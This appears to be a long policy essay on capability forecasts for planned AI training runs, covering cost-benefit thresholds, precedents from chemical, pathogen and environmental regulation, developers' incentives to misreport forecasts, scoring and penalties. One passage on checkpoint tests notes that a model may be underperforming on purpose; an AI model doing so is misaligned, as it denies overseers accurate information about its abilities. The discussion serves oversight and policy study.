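The estimate of $500 million comes from multiplying four uncertain quantities, which are the number of groups, the share that attack, the rise in their success rate and the damage per attack. If each could be wrong by a factor of two and the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical error in the result is a factor of four, giving a range from $125 million to $2 billion. If all four errors are in the same direction, the result is wrong by a factor of 16.

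The forecast of Model L's ability is less uncertain than this. The developer put the model's chance of reaching 80% at 26% when ignoring post-training and 70% when including it, a factor of 2.7. A government with a fairly good capability forecast might therefore learn more from studying attackers and defences than from asking the developer for a better forecast. Its security agencies may already know more about criminal groups than the developer does.

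The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that researchers have no agreed method for turning test results into estimates of real-world risk, and that any method requires a lot of judgement. Even realistic tests can overstate the danger if they give novices a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, which removes obstacles that a real attacker would face. They can also understate it, because a study may be too small to detect uplift.

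### When a measure is worth its cost

Once officials have a rough estimate of the harm, they can weigh it against the cost of a measure, as in the example of Model K's security. In general, a measure is worth taking if

p × L > C

A measure is worth taking if p > C/L, where p is the probability that the model crosses the threshold, C is the cost of the measure, and L is the loss the measure would avoid if the model crosses it. A measure that costs a fifth of the loss it would avoid is therefore worth taking only if that probability is above 20%.

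Stronger security costs $80 million and would avoid $400 million of the $500 million loss if Model L crosses the threshold. It avoids $104 million on average if the probability of crossing is 26%, and $280 million if it is 70%, so it is worth buying in both cases. Delaying the run for six months while companies fix their software would avoid the same losses but costs $160 million, so it is worth doing at 70% but not at 26%.

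The developer's mistake about post-training therefore reverses the decision about the delay but not the one about security. If the true chance is 70% and officials rely on 26%, they decide against the delay and give up an average net benefit of $120 million. If the true chance is 26% and they rely on 70%, they pay $160 million to avoid an average loss of $104 million, which wastes $56 million. In this example, underestimating the chance costs about twice as much as overestimating it. An official who thought the two figures equally likely to be right would use their average, 48%, and order the delay.

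Uncertainty about the harm can matter even more. If the loss avoided is $100 million, a quarter of the estimate, neither measure is worth its cost at either probability. Both are worthwhile at either probability if the loss avoided is $1.6 billion. In both cases, a better forecast of Model L's score would not change the decision.

The rule also simplifies by assuming that the danger jumps at the threshold. A model that scores 79% is hardly less dangerous than one that scores 81%. Officials could instead estimate a separate loss for each band of scores, but they would then also need a probability for each band.

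### Choosing a response

Because forecasts are unreliable, officials should also consider what happens if they act on one that proves too high. The table lists four responses for Model L, ordered from easiest to hardest to undo. The figures are invented.

| Response | Cost | Loss avoided if the model crosses | Worthwhile above | If the forecast was too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book outside evaluators for the month the model is due | $2 million | $100 million | 2% | Officials cancel and lose a fee |
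| Tighten security during training | $80 million | $400 million | 20% | The developer relaxes the rules, but its research has been slower |
| Delay the run by six months | $160 million | $400 million | 40% | Officials lift the delay, but nobody gets the months back |
| Prepare defenders, for example by fixing software in hospitals and power companies | $30 million | $200 million | 15% | Nobody gets the money back, but the software stays safer |

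The harm a mistaken response would do matters as well as how easily officials can undo it. They can't undo the work of preparing defenders, but they will seldom regret it, because fixed software also resists attackers who use other models. They can lift a delay in a day, but a mistaken delay would do more harm than any other mistake in the table, because a rival may take the lead in the meantime. If that rival is less careful, the delay could even increase the risk.

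The responses also overlap, so officials should judge each further measure by how much it would reduce the remaining loss. Once stronger security has removed $400 million of a $500 million loss, a delay can prevent at most the other $100 million. A delay costing $160 million would then not be worthwhile, even if the model were certain to cross the threshold. A delay makes most sense when the cheaper measures can't be ready in time.

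The kind of danger affects how early the response has to come. According to the Frontier Model Forum, misuse by attackers with few resources usually becomes a serious concern only when many people can use a model, so developers can deal with it closer to release. Abilities that would help a sophisticated attacker need an earlier response because such an attacker might steal the weights during training. Autonomous and deceptive abilities also need one because they could cause trouble even in a controlled setting. If a developer forecasts in January that Model L will be good at advanced hacking, security therefore needs to be in place by the start of training, but the response to a forecast that it will help amateurs write convincing fraudulent emails can wait for test results.

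Officials could also respond in stages, booking evaluators in January and deciding about costlier measures after the first checkpoint. This works if danger grows gradually enough for tests to reveal it. The Forum similarly says that releases a developer can quickly modify help with risks that escalate continuously, but much less with sudden, severe harm.

### New chemicals

The American review of new chemicals is the closest precedent for regulating an untested product based on a prediction. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before manufacturing a new chemical. The company must describe the chemical's structure, expected production and intended uses, and submit any test results it has, but it doesn't have to run any tests first.

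Most companies have little test data to hand over. *Chemical Regulation* (2005), by the congressional watchdog GAO, gives EPA's estimate that most notices contained no test data and only about 15% contained health or safety data. Some tests take over a year and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. According to EPA, the notice today still needs to include only "existing available test data".

When a new chemical lacks test data, EPA predicts its toxicity by comparing it with tested chemicals that have a similar molecular structure. It uses these predictions mainly for screening. In 2005 about 20% of notices for new chemicals went on to a full review, and the agency dropped or set aside the rest because it expected low toxicity or little exposure.

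EPA (1993) tested its predictions in a joint study with the European Community, which did require tests before a chemical went on sale. The study compared predictions for up to 144 chemicals with the European test results.

| Property | Agreement between prediction and test |
|---|---|
| Whether the chemical causes mutations | 94% |
| Whether it breaks down easily in the environment | 93% |
| Short-term toxicity to fish | 82% |
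| How easily it dissolves in water | 68% |
| General toxicity to the body after repeated doses | 57% |

EPA's staff underestimated general toxicity more often than they overestimated it. For 27% of the chemicals, or about 37 of 138, they predicted low concern when the 28-day test supported a higher level. They predicted too much concern for only 14%. Most of the underestimates were small, often a single step on a five-step scale. In a separate comparison of short-term poisoning by mouth, EPA missed appreciable toxicity in about 12% of chemicals.

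These results are hard to reconcile with EPA's 2005 statement to GAO that its models were more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a danger. That may have been true of some properties, but not of general toxicity in the joint study. Individual errors can also be very large. Denison, a scientist at the advocacy group Environmental Defense Fund, cites a chemical that was about a thousand times more toxic to aquatic life than EPA had predicted.

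Denison also describes how the method deals with something new. A company notified EPA of a carbon nanotube, a microscopic tube of carbon atoms, and supplied no test data. Other research had shown that some nanotubes behave like asbestos in the body, so EPA restricted workers' exposure and required a test. EPA had no comparable evidence about environmental harm, and concluded that it expected no significant environmental effects. A forecaster who compares a planned AI model with earlier ones could make the same mistake by assuming that the new model won't have any abilities that earlier models lacked.

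EPA had poor options when a prediction proved wrong. Before manufacture, it could restrict a chemical until the company supplied test data. If it had imposed no controls by the time manufacture began, it could no longer use its powers over new chemicals and had to rely on the rules for existing ones, which put a much heavier burden of proof on the government. Companies could also make far more of a chemical than they had estimated, or sell it for other uses, usually without telling the agency.

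Since Congress strengthened the law in 2016, EPA has had to make one of five formal determinations about a chemical's risk before the company may start manufacturing, as EPA's *Updates to New Chemicals Regulations under the Toxic Substances Control Act* explains. A chemical can no longer enter production just because the deadline has passed, but the requirement has created delays. GAO reported in February 2023 that EPA typically met the 90-day deadline less than 10% of the time. A similar rule for AI would have to work for developers who plan a training run two months ahead.

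European officials drew a different conclusion from the joint study. Some of the predictions impressed them, but they would not let predictions replace tests, partly because a dozen national authorities had to apply the rules consistently and could not all rely on one experienced team. EPA (1993) records, in the study's European conclusions, a compromise they might have accepted, under which a prediction could put a chemical into a danger category but could never keep it out of one.

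Under this one-way rule, officials could require stronger security for Model L because of a 70% forecast, but they could not use a 26% forecast to excuse the developer from a standard that otherwise applied. The rule limits the damage from forecasts that are too low, and it makes sense when extra safeguards are a small burden compared with the loss they could prevent. It makes less sense for a delay, because officials could never cancel one in response to a reassuring forecast.

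EPA's review of new chemicals is only partly comparable to assessing planned AI models. A chemical has a fixed structure, and EPA assesses the same molecule that the company later makes. A planned model has no structure to examine, and two models with similar designs can differ in capabilities because of their data and post-training. EPA also reviews many hundreds of chemicals a year, so it can learn how often its methods fail. A regulator of frontier AI might see a dozen models in that time, so it would learn this more slowly.

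### Dangerous pathogen research

Biologists sometimes change a virus or bacterium to learn how it might become more dangerous. Once the experiment succeeds, the dangerous organism exists, so American policy has to be based on the research's likely results. A U.S. Senate bill, for example, defines one category of risky research by what it "can be reasonably anticipated" to produce.

The White House adopted different wording in the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which it approved on 20 July 2026 to replace a 2024 policy. Federal agencies may no longer fund research on a biological agent if the research "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes and the results could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a disease spread more easily and making it resist treatment.

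Research that could "potentially" have such an outcome can still be funded, but an independent body must review it first, normally within 90 days. The test is whether experts would expect the outcome with "non-trivial likelihood". They don't need to be confident that it will happen, but a technically possible outcome doesn't count if it is highly unlikely. The policy attaches no percentage to either standard.

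This structure fits the rule about costs. A review is a small burden compared with an outbreak, so a fairly low probability is enough to require one. A ban deprives society of the benefits of the research, so it needs a "substantial" risk. For Model L, both 26% and 70% would probably count as non-trivial and lead to a review, but officials could disagree about whether 26% was substantial. A regulator that wanted to avoid this disagreement would have to put numerical thresholds in its regulations.

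The policy is stricter than the old chemicals law about what happens when a prediction proves wrong. A scientist whose work unexpectedly might meet the definition of the banned research must stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. If the scientist fails to recognise and report such a result, both the scientist and the institution can lose their current federal funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years. The review body may also audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project carries no such risk. Over time, those audits could show how often scientists underestimate the risk, since the policy includes no figures on this.

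The system is new. The policy gave agencies 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance to research institutions, and 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to write the requirements into grants and contracts. An earlier suspension of funding for potentially dangerous work continues until the guidance and the review body are in place. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that some infectious-disease experts fear the restrictions will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. If they are right, predictions that err on the side of caution also harm public health.

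The duty to stop and report would transfer fairly well to a training run that exceeded its forecast, but much of the rest of the policy would not. The main penalty is the loss of federal money, and the leading AI developers can train models without it. The policy also covers research that "seeks" a listed outcome. Developers try to make each model better at programming, which often makes it better at hacking, so a similar rule for AI could cover nearly every large run. The policy does not ban research done purely on computers, even to design new biological agents, unless it involves certain foreign entities. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that a White House group will monitor that area instead.

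### Environmental impact predictions

Before a company builds a mine or a port, it often has to predict how the project will affect water, air and wildlife. These predictions can determine whether the project goes ahead, yet researchers have seldom checked them. *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, a page by EIANZ, a professional body in Australia and New Zealand, mentions only "a handful of studies" of their accuracy and says that practitioners often complain about the lack of follow-up.

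*Auditing the precision and accuracy of environmental impact predictions in Australia* (Buckley, 1991) reports the first such audit of a whole country. Many statements in the companies' documents were too vague to test, so Buckley selected only quantitative predictions that monitoring data could confirm or refute. Their average accuracy was 44%, with a standard error of 5 points. This figure measures how close the predictions came to the outcomes, rather than the share that were right.

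Average accuracy was 33% when the actual impact was greater than predicted, compared with 53% when it was as predicted or less severe. Part of this gap is expected because the second group includes every prediction that was exactly right. But the gap is still a reason for officials to plan for larger errors on the harmful side than a symmetrical tolerance range would allow.

A later British study, *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, used a looser standard and reached a more favourable result. It covered 865 predictions from 28 projects. The researchers could check only 488 of them and judged 79% of those accurate or nearly so, which is fewer than half of all 865.

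A regulator can't respond to a wrong prediction if nobody checks it. Both audits were research projects that looked back at decisions already made. By then the mine or housing estate had been built, and the government could at most require repairs or changes in how the site operated. A government that collected capability forecasts could find the wrong ones with fairly little effort by accepting only forecasts that specify a test and a date, and by recording each result.

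AI forecasts could be checked sooner than many environmental predictions, since developers test their models within months, whereas some environmental effects take years to appear. But they would be harder to check in other ways. Dust from a mine can be measured in the same unit before and after the mine opens, but a hacking test may become too easy, or its tasks may change, between the forecast and the result. An environmental prediction also concerns one place, while anyone who steals a model's weights can copy them and use them anywhere.

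### Which planned runs need more assessment

Developers already use rough forecasts to decide how closely to examine a planned model. The Frontier Model Forum describes how some of them do it. A compute threshold filters out small runs, except for specialised ones such as models trained mainly on biological sequences. For the remaining runs, research staff and assessment staff look for signs of a large jump in ability:

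- the developer plans the model as a major launch in its most capable series;
- the design or training method is significantly better, so that the same compute produces a stronger model;
- the run will use a lot of compute;
- the model will handle particular kinds of input or output, such as images or sound.

This is more useful than a compute threshold alone because it covers post-training runs as well as pretraining. A much better reinforcement learning method would be a reason to examine Model L more closely, even if nobody could yet say how much the method would add.

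If staff expect a model to go well beyond the current frontier or gain a dangerous ability, they may work out in advance how someone could misuse it. They can then recommend more safeguards, closer monitoring during training, or changes to the training data. Developers can make those data changes only before or early in training, so a later test can't replace an early forecast for this purpose.

The developer runs further tests during training. If a score is unexpectedly high, the developer can tighten security for the rest of the run. An unexpectedly low score also deserves attention, because the test may be faulty or the model may be underperforming on purpose. To recognize either result as unexpected, staff need an earlier expectation, although it could come from the pattern of previous models instead of a formal forecast.

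Under the Forum's approach, unlike the Europeans' one-way rule, a model that staff expect to stay well below the frontier typically skips the full assessment, and the early screening counts as enough evidence that its risk is lower. When plans may change and staff are unsure, they assess the model. Skipping the assessment saves effort on the many small models that developers train, and a mistake matters less for a model far behind the leaders, because attackers can already use better ones.

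EPA's record on general toxicity suggests that a government should not stop investigating a run near the frontier just because the prediction is low. A government could use the Forum's signs to select runs for extra scrutiny and still require a basic test of every large model. The Forum says developers can finish mostly automated comparisons with earlier models within days with current methods, so the basic test would add little time to a run that lasts for months.

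## Whether developers would forecast honestly

A developer that uses forecasts only to decide which of its own models to test has little reason to distort them. If a government bases duties on those forecasts, the developer can save money by predicting a weaker model. But it also has a reason to predict a stronger one, because investors and job applicants would rather hear that.

### Reasons to forecast low or high

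The most direct reason for a developer to forecast low is to save money. Stronger security for Model L costs $80 million, and it was worth requiring if the model had more than a 20% chance of passing the hacking threshold. A developer that files 15% avoids that expense, at least for a while. A low forecast also attracts fewer questions and may help in court. If thieves stole Model L and used it to shut down hospitals, and the victims sued, a developer that had filed a forecast of 70% would find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack.

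Other audiences reward high forecasts. Investors in an unprofitable AI company are paying for its future models, and leading researchers want to work on the best ones. Politicians are more likely to listen to a company they think is about to change the economy. A leading company might welcome strict rules if its rivals would find them harder to meet. The heads of AI companies have predicted much faster progress than most of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel did. They could be exaggerating, sincerely optimistic, or drawing on private knowledge. Some outsiders' forecasts for 2026 soon looked too low, so the companies' confidence may have been partly justified.

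A company can tell investors that Model L will do most of a programmer's work while telling officials that it has only a 15% chance of passing the hacking threshold. Skill at programming often brings skill at hacking, so an official who saw both statements could ask the developer to reconcile them. The developer can avoid the question with a vague statement such as "We expect significant gains", which pleases investors without alarming officials and is hard to prove wrong.

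### When the two costs keep a developer honest

In *Certified Safe*, Salvador expects developers to forecast accurately because a forecast that is too high would lead to unnecessary safeguards, and one that is too low would lead to a pause in training. Whether he is right depends on how burdensome the safeguards and the pause would be.

Suppose Model L's developer privately puts the chance of passing the threshold at 70%. If it files that figure, it pays $80 million for security before training. If it files 15%, it pays nothing unless a checkpoint test shows that the model will pass the threshold. In that case it has to buy the security after all, and pause training while it does so. The honest forecast is the cheaper choice only if

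q × (S + P) > S

where q is the developer's private estimate, S is the cost of the security and P is the cost of the pause. If officials can't order a pause, P is zero and the low forecast costs $56 million on average, which saves the developer $24 million. The table shows how expensive a pause has to be to remove the saving.

| Developer's private estimate | Share of low forecasts that officials catch when the model passes the threshold | The pause must cost more than |
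|---|---|---|
| 70% | All | $34 million |
| 70% | Half | $149 million |
| 26% | All | $228 million |
| 26% | Half | $535 million |

Salvador's claim is therefore strongest for a developer that is fairly sure its model will pass the threshold and expects officials to notice. It is weakest for a developer that sees only a one-in-four chance of passing, although the security is worth requiring even then. Officials could threaten a longer pause, but one costing $535 million would also punish developers that had made an honest mistake.

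The threat has no force if nobody can stop the run, as in the proposals for filing without a licence. It also fails if the checkpoint tests don't reveal the problem. The developer runs those tests, and it can make a low forecast look right by testing carelessly. *Certified Safe* lists reasons for a developer to falsify results: the model may be unsafe, the developer may want overwhelming evidence to speed up approval, or some results may look bad. Even honest tests may come too late. If most of Model L's gain from post-training arrives after the last checkpoint, little training will be left to pause.

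A high forecast costs the developer money only if it triggers safeguards that the developer wouldn't have bought anyway. If the law requires the same security for every large run, neither exaggerating nor understating the forecast changes what the developer spends on security. Such a rule is probably the most reliable way to remove the incentive to forecast low, but it means officials can no longer use the forecast to decide which runs need more protection.

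Developers could also avoid making an informative forecast by filing a wide tolerance range. A developer that expects a score of 85% could file a range of 40% to 95%, which would almost certainly contain the result. Officials can discourage unnecessarily wide ranges by basing safeguards on the top of the range, as the Board did with Model K.

### What companies have published

Europe's Code of Practice asks signatories to estimate when they will have a model above the highest risk tier their models have reached, but the date they give does not automatically trigger a pause or extra safeguards. Neither of the consequences Salvador describes therefore applies, so a company has little reason to be precise.

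METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that follow the Code, shows what a precise answer would look like. The company fills in the probability that it will exceed its current cyber tier within a stated number of months, and the dates by which it estimates a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having done so. It also gives its justification, assumptions and sources of uncertainty.

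The template also defines an example tier that testers could measure. A model reaches it by solving half of the hacking challenges that take a typical expert eight hours. The template requires stronger security before the company develops such a model, so the company would know from the forecast date when to start work.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is much less specific. OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May as the public summary of the framework it maintains under the Code. The summary describes three tiers of cyber ability in some detail but gives no date or probability for reaching the next one. Its cautious statements concern models that OpenAI can already test. For example, OpenAI treats a single round of tests as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model can do. The full version that OpenAI gives to the AI Office may contain such an estimate, but outsiders can't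 check.

OpenAI's third cyber tier is worded almost the same as its Critical level, which the company says Astra has reached. The Code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached (quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). Unless OpenAI has added a fourth tier since May, its public framework no longer contains a higher level of cyber ability to forecast.

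Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has no section on when models will reach its capability thresholds, which it calls "Critical Capability Levels". It sets lower "alert thresholds", which are meant to give a warning if a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. To place an alert threshold, Google has to judge how much a model could improve between two assessments. That judgement is a capability forecast, but the framework doesn't state it as a number that could be compared with the result. Google also writes that it can't always anticipate which safeguards future models will need, so it may choose them only once a model reaches a critical level.

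Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The company says the framework covers tiers of ability, safeguards, protection of the weights and responses to incidents. Its description mentions no estimated dates, but that is only weak evidence that the framework contains none. Anthropic also keeps a public roadmap of goals for its safety work, and announced in April that it had achieved two of them. Outsiders can compare some of these goals with what the company did, but the goals are plans for safety research and don't predict what a model will be able to do.

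METR's comparison of twelve companies' safety policies lists nine elements that many of them share, such as capability thresholds and conditions for halting development. Forecasts of when a model will pass a threshold are not among the nine. Some of the thresholds would also make forecasts hard to judge. Microsoft, for example, uses qualitative thresholds because they offer flexibility, but that flexibility leaves room to argue about whether a forecast came true. xAI and Magic, a developer of coding models, rely more on benchmark scores, which would be easier to predict and check.

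If an exact date could embarrass a company and would bring it no benefit, we would expect its documents to be vague. Vague documents therefore don't show that companies are hiding dangerous forecasts.

### OpenAI's warnings before Astra

OpenAI came closer to a public forecast in December 2025. Coulton (2025) reported in a Bloomberg brief that the company was planning as though new models could pose a "High" risk. It was also training its models to handle harmful requests safely and setting up an advisory group of security experts.

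High is the level below Critical in OpenAI's policy. A High model can significantly increase existing dangers and needs safeguards before release. A Critical model could create a new kind of danger and needs safeguards even during development. Less than nine months after the December report, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached Critical in cyber.

Events therefore supported the December assumption, but it would have been hard to prove wrong. It named no model, date or probability, and OpenAI could have defended it as a sensible precaution even if no model had ever reached High. It was useful for planning safeguards because staff had nothing to gain by arguing that the next model would be weaker. But it was incomplete as a warning because it didn't cover Critical, the level that turned out to matter. If OpenAI had estimated in December even a 20% chance of having a Critical model by September,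 it would have had a reason to start hardening its research systems long before August.

OpenAI could already test Astra when it said in August that it could not rule out the Critical level, which it confirmed 25 days later. The statement was partly against the company's interest because a Critical model needs costly controls. But it also advertised Astra's ability, so it is poor evidence of how candid OpenAI would be in a forecast that could only hurt the company.

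GPT-4 is still the clearest case in which OpenAI has published both a prediction and the outcome. The company admitted where its method had predicted wrongly, which counts in its favour. However, it published the predictions together with the results, so readers have to trust that it didn't leave out less successful ones. A developer could remove this doubt by giving each forecast to a government or an auditor before training starts.

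### Comparing a forecast with the compute

Belfield's cross-check, which compares a forecast with the rest of the filing, would catch some low forecasts. The results of Model L's trial models imply a 26% chance of passing the threshold even without any gain from post-training. A forecast of 15% would contradict the developer's own data, giving officials good reason to question it. But the developer could file 26% and leave out what it knows about post-training. That forecast would be consistent with the compute, and it would lead officials to require the stronger security but not the six-month delay.

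The comparison with compute therefore limits how far a developer can understate a forecast, but it can't reveal trial runs the developer left out of its filing.

### Scoring probabilities afterwards

Officials can also wait for the results and measure how good each developer's forecasts were. A common measure is the Brier score, which for n forecasts is

B = (1/n) × Σ (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

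Suppose two developers, Ash and Birch, each file five forecasts that a model will pass a threshold, and that the same three of the five events happen for both.

| Forecast | Ash | Birch | Did the model pass? | Ash's squared error | Birch's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | Yes | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 60% | 20% | Yes | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 20% | 5% | No | 0.04 | 0.0025 |
| 4 | 80% | 40% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.36 |
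| 5 | 40% | 10% | No | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Brier score | | | | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Birch scored worse than if it had forecast 50% every time, but five forecasts are too few to prove that it lied. If Birch's probabilities were right and the events were independent, there was still about a 5% chance that three or more models would pass. If a single new training method improved all five models, an honest developer could easily have underestimated every one. If none of the models had passed, Birch would have scored 0.06 and Ash 0.34, so a developer that understates its forecasts can score very well in a year when few models pass.

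Over many forecasts, however, the Brier score rewards honesty. If a developer believes the probability is q but states p, the score it should expect is

q × (1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term depends only on how uncertain the event is, and the developer can make the other term zero by forecasting the probability it believes. If the developer believes the probability is 70%, the expected score is 0.21 for an honest forecast and about 0.40 for a forecast of 26%.

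The score has to matter to the developer as much as the savings from forecasting a lower risk. Suppose a developer saves $400,000 in safeguards for each percentage point it lowers its forecast, and the government charges a fee of $100 million multiplied by the Brier score. The developer then gains most by stating a figure 20 points below what it believes. If the multiplier is $400 million, it understates by only 5 points, but an honest developer with a belief of 70% would still pay $84 million on average, only because the event was uncertain. Officials could reduce this unfairness by charging only for scores worse than an independent panel's. Instead of charging a fee, they could also require wider safety buffers from developers with poor records.

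The vague statements that companies prefer can't be scored. If "cannot rule out" meant a 10% chance that Astra was Critical, the squared error was 0.81, but if it meant 60%, the error was 0.16.

To score a forecast, someone also has to decide whether the model reached the threshold. OpenAI describes its own decision on this as "a holistic judgment", informed by test results and other evidence. A developer that had filed a low forecast could protect its record by deciding that the model had fallen just short. To prevent this, an outside body would have to make the decision, or the forecast would have to name a test that settles it. Even then, a developer could avoid a bad score by cancelling the model or changing it so much that the forecast no longer applied.

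### Protection for honest errors

A developer that fears punishment for every wrong forecast will say as little as possible. American securities law deals with a similar problem. Investors want companies to predict their revenue, but companies worry that shareholders will sue if the predictions are wrong. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a "safe harbour" from such lawsuits. It protects a company that labels a statement as a forecast and adds meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong. It also protects a company if the shareholders can't prove that it knew the forecast was false.

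The protection doesn't cover statements made in a company's first public share offering or in its formal financial statements, and it doesn't prevent the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator, from bringing its own case. It also doesn't cover claims about the present. If Model L's developer made a filing under similar rules, "we expect a score of 73%" could be protected, but "our largest trial model scored 12%" could not, because the developer already knows whether it is true. The warnings would also have to be specific. An official would learn nothing from "results may vary", but would have learned the main weakness in the Model L forecast from "this forecast leaves out post-training, which could add ten points or more".

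A government should be careful about copying the American rule exactly. Several federal appeals courts have read its two protections as alternatives, so a company that gives adequate warnings may escape a shareholder lawsuit even if it knew its forecast was false. A rule for forecasts about public safety would be better if it required both adequate warnings and an honest belief in the forecast.

California's SB 53 is stricter in this respect. It prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, but exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that filed a forecast of 26% because its staff forgot about post-training would have acted in good faith, but the forecast may not have been reasonable, since most experts would now expect a developer to include post-training.

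A safe harbour gives regulators no way to detect a lie, and it may reward a developer for avoiding evidence that could raise its forecast. A developer that suspects another trial run would have this effect can skip the run and honestly report the lower figure. A law could limit this by specifying the trials that a developer must carry out before it files its forecast.

### Penalties and proof

Anthropic has proposed a federal law that would make it illegal for a company to lie about its compliance with its own safety framework. PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* reports that attorneys general could seek civil penalties for material violations, but companies would first have 30 days to correct them.

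This proposal would cover few dishonest forecasts. A developer that filed a forecast of 15% while believing the true figure was 70% would have broken the rule only if it had promised accurate forecasts in its framework. The correction period, which makes sense for a missing document, would weaken the penalty further, because a developer that understated a forecast could wait until somebody noticed, file the true figure and pay nothing.

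The size of the penalty matters too. The low forecast for Model L saved its developer $24 million on average if officials couldn't order a pause. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would not deter the developer, even if prosecutors were certain to win. If they had a one-in-four chance of proving the case, the penalty would have to exceed $96 million to deter the developer.

Prosecutors would rarely have a good chance of proving that a developer's forecast was dishonest without internal documents. The best evidence would be a different forecast that the company used for its own budget or showed to investors. A developer that never wrote down a different forecast would be difficult to convict.

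### Insiders and outside evaluators

An employee who has seen both a company's internal forecast and the one it filed can tell officials if they differ. Anthropic's proposal would make it illegal to punish staff who raise concerns about violations of a company's framework, and SB 53 already protects some whistleblowers. For forecasts, the protection would have to cover an employee who reports that a filing doesn't match the internal estimate, even if no law required that estimate and no one has been harmed yet.

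Whistleblowers are most useful against a deliberate lie that many people know about. If three executives agree on the filed figure and the research staff never see it, nobody who might object can compare it with the company's internal forecast. Employees may also own shares that would lose value if the company had to delay a model.

Outside evaluators who work inside the company can check a forecast without waiting for someone to come forward. They can read the trial results, fit the scaling law themselves and ask the company to explain if its filed forecast is lower. Current policies promise less. OpenAI's framework states only that the company "may" seek input from outside experts. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a staff member of the research organisation GovAI, criticises Google for not specifying when experts would be involved or what information they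 would receive.

Anthropic has gone further with its Risk Reports, the regular assessments it promises in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, has been able to request an outside review of these reports and must approve the reviewers. This makes it harder for managers to pick a lenient reviewer, but it would encourage honest forecasts only if the reports contained forecasts.

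Evaluators see only what the company shows them, and those who want to be invited back may hesitate to accuse it of lying. They can also make the same honest mistakes as the company. If the company's researchers and the evaluators both underestimate a new training method, the filed forecast will be too low even though it matches the internal forecast and the trial results.

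## Who should see the forecasts

Someone outside the company has to read a forecast to check whether the developer made it honestly. But each additional reader could leak it or profit from it.

Suppose that in January the developer of Model L writes down the following forecast:

- Pretraining will run from 1 April to late August on 200,000 chips at a named site, and will use 10²⁷ FLOP.
- The finished model will score about 85% on the hacking test, with a two-thirds chance of a score between 71% and 92%.
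- There is a 66% chance that it will pass the 80% threshold.

### What rivals could learn

A rival could work out much of the developer's business plan from these three lines. If the developer usually releases a model five months after pretraining ends, Model L should appear in late January. If a chip-hour costs $2, the pretraining run will cost about $1.4 billion, which suggests how much the developer will have to charge its customers.

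The rival could even learn something about the developer's methods. If the rival's own scaling law predicts a score of 73% for 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining and the developer forecasts 85%, the difference suggests that the developer has a post-training method that roughly doubles the model's odds of solving a problem. The rival wouldn't know what the method is, but it would know that one probably exists and is worth looking for.

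A high forecast could also make rivals hurry. A company that had planned eight weeks of safety tests and a February release might cut the tests to three weeks to launch before Model L. Developers already boast about their future models, so some of this pressure exists without any filing. But a dated forecast with a number is more useful to a rival than a boast, especially if the developer could be penalized for lying.

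### What thieves and traders could learn

A foreign intelligence service that wants to steal a powerful hacking model has to decide which training run to attack. It may need months to recruit an employee or find a weakness in the developer's network. With the January forecast, it would know which run to attack and would have until pretraining ended in late August to prepare.

A developer's capability forecast may need more protection than the address of the training site, which is harder to hide. Belfield argues that a cluster that uses a gigawatt of power makes economic sense only for training a frontier model, so outsiders will increasingly be able to tell where such training takes place. Satellite images can also show gas turbines or a connection to a nearby power plant, but not a forecast that a model has a 66% chance of passing a hacking threshold.

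Investors could make money from the forecast too. If they expected Model L to be much better than its competitors, they might buy shares in the developer's listed chip supplier or sell shares in a software company whose product Model L could replace. This concern will grow as developers prepare to list their own shares. A fund that saw the forecast a day early and made 5% on a $100 million position would gain $5 million, so it could pay well for a leak.

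American law already bars federal employees and members of Congress from trading on confidential information they get through their work. The law is harder to enforce when an official passes on a hint and someone else makes the trade. Publishing the forecast would remove the insiders' advantage because all investors would see it at the same time, but thieves and rivals would see it too.

### What companies may tell each other

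Developers might want to share forecasts with each other to prepare for the same dangers. Competition law limits this because rivals that know each other's plans can compete less without explicitly agreeing to. If two developers knew that neither would release a better model before January, both could keep their prices high until then.

According to Belfield, sharing sensitive information with the public or a government shouldn't raise competition concerns, but sharing it privately with selected competitors might. He suggests that companies share only what is necessary, or send it through a third party or a government.

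*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes sharing reports about risks with other developers, but not the details of upcoming training runs. It acknowledges that the two categories overlap. The 66% figure for Model L is a warning about risk, but competitors could also use it to judge how good the model will be.

In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits when they share signs of a cyberattack or ways to defend against one, and it includes an exemption from antitrust law. A forecast about a planned model would probably not qualify, because it describes neither a present threat nor a defence. The law expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that 35 business associations support a provision, which the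 House has already passed, that would extend the law through 2035. Congress could write a similar exemption for forecasts, but it would have to stop companies from using it to coordinate their releases.

### Belfield's weighing

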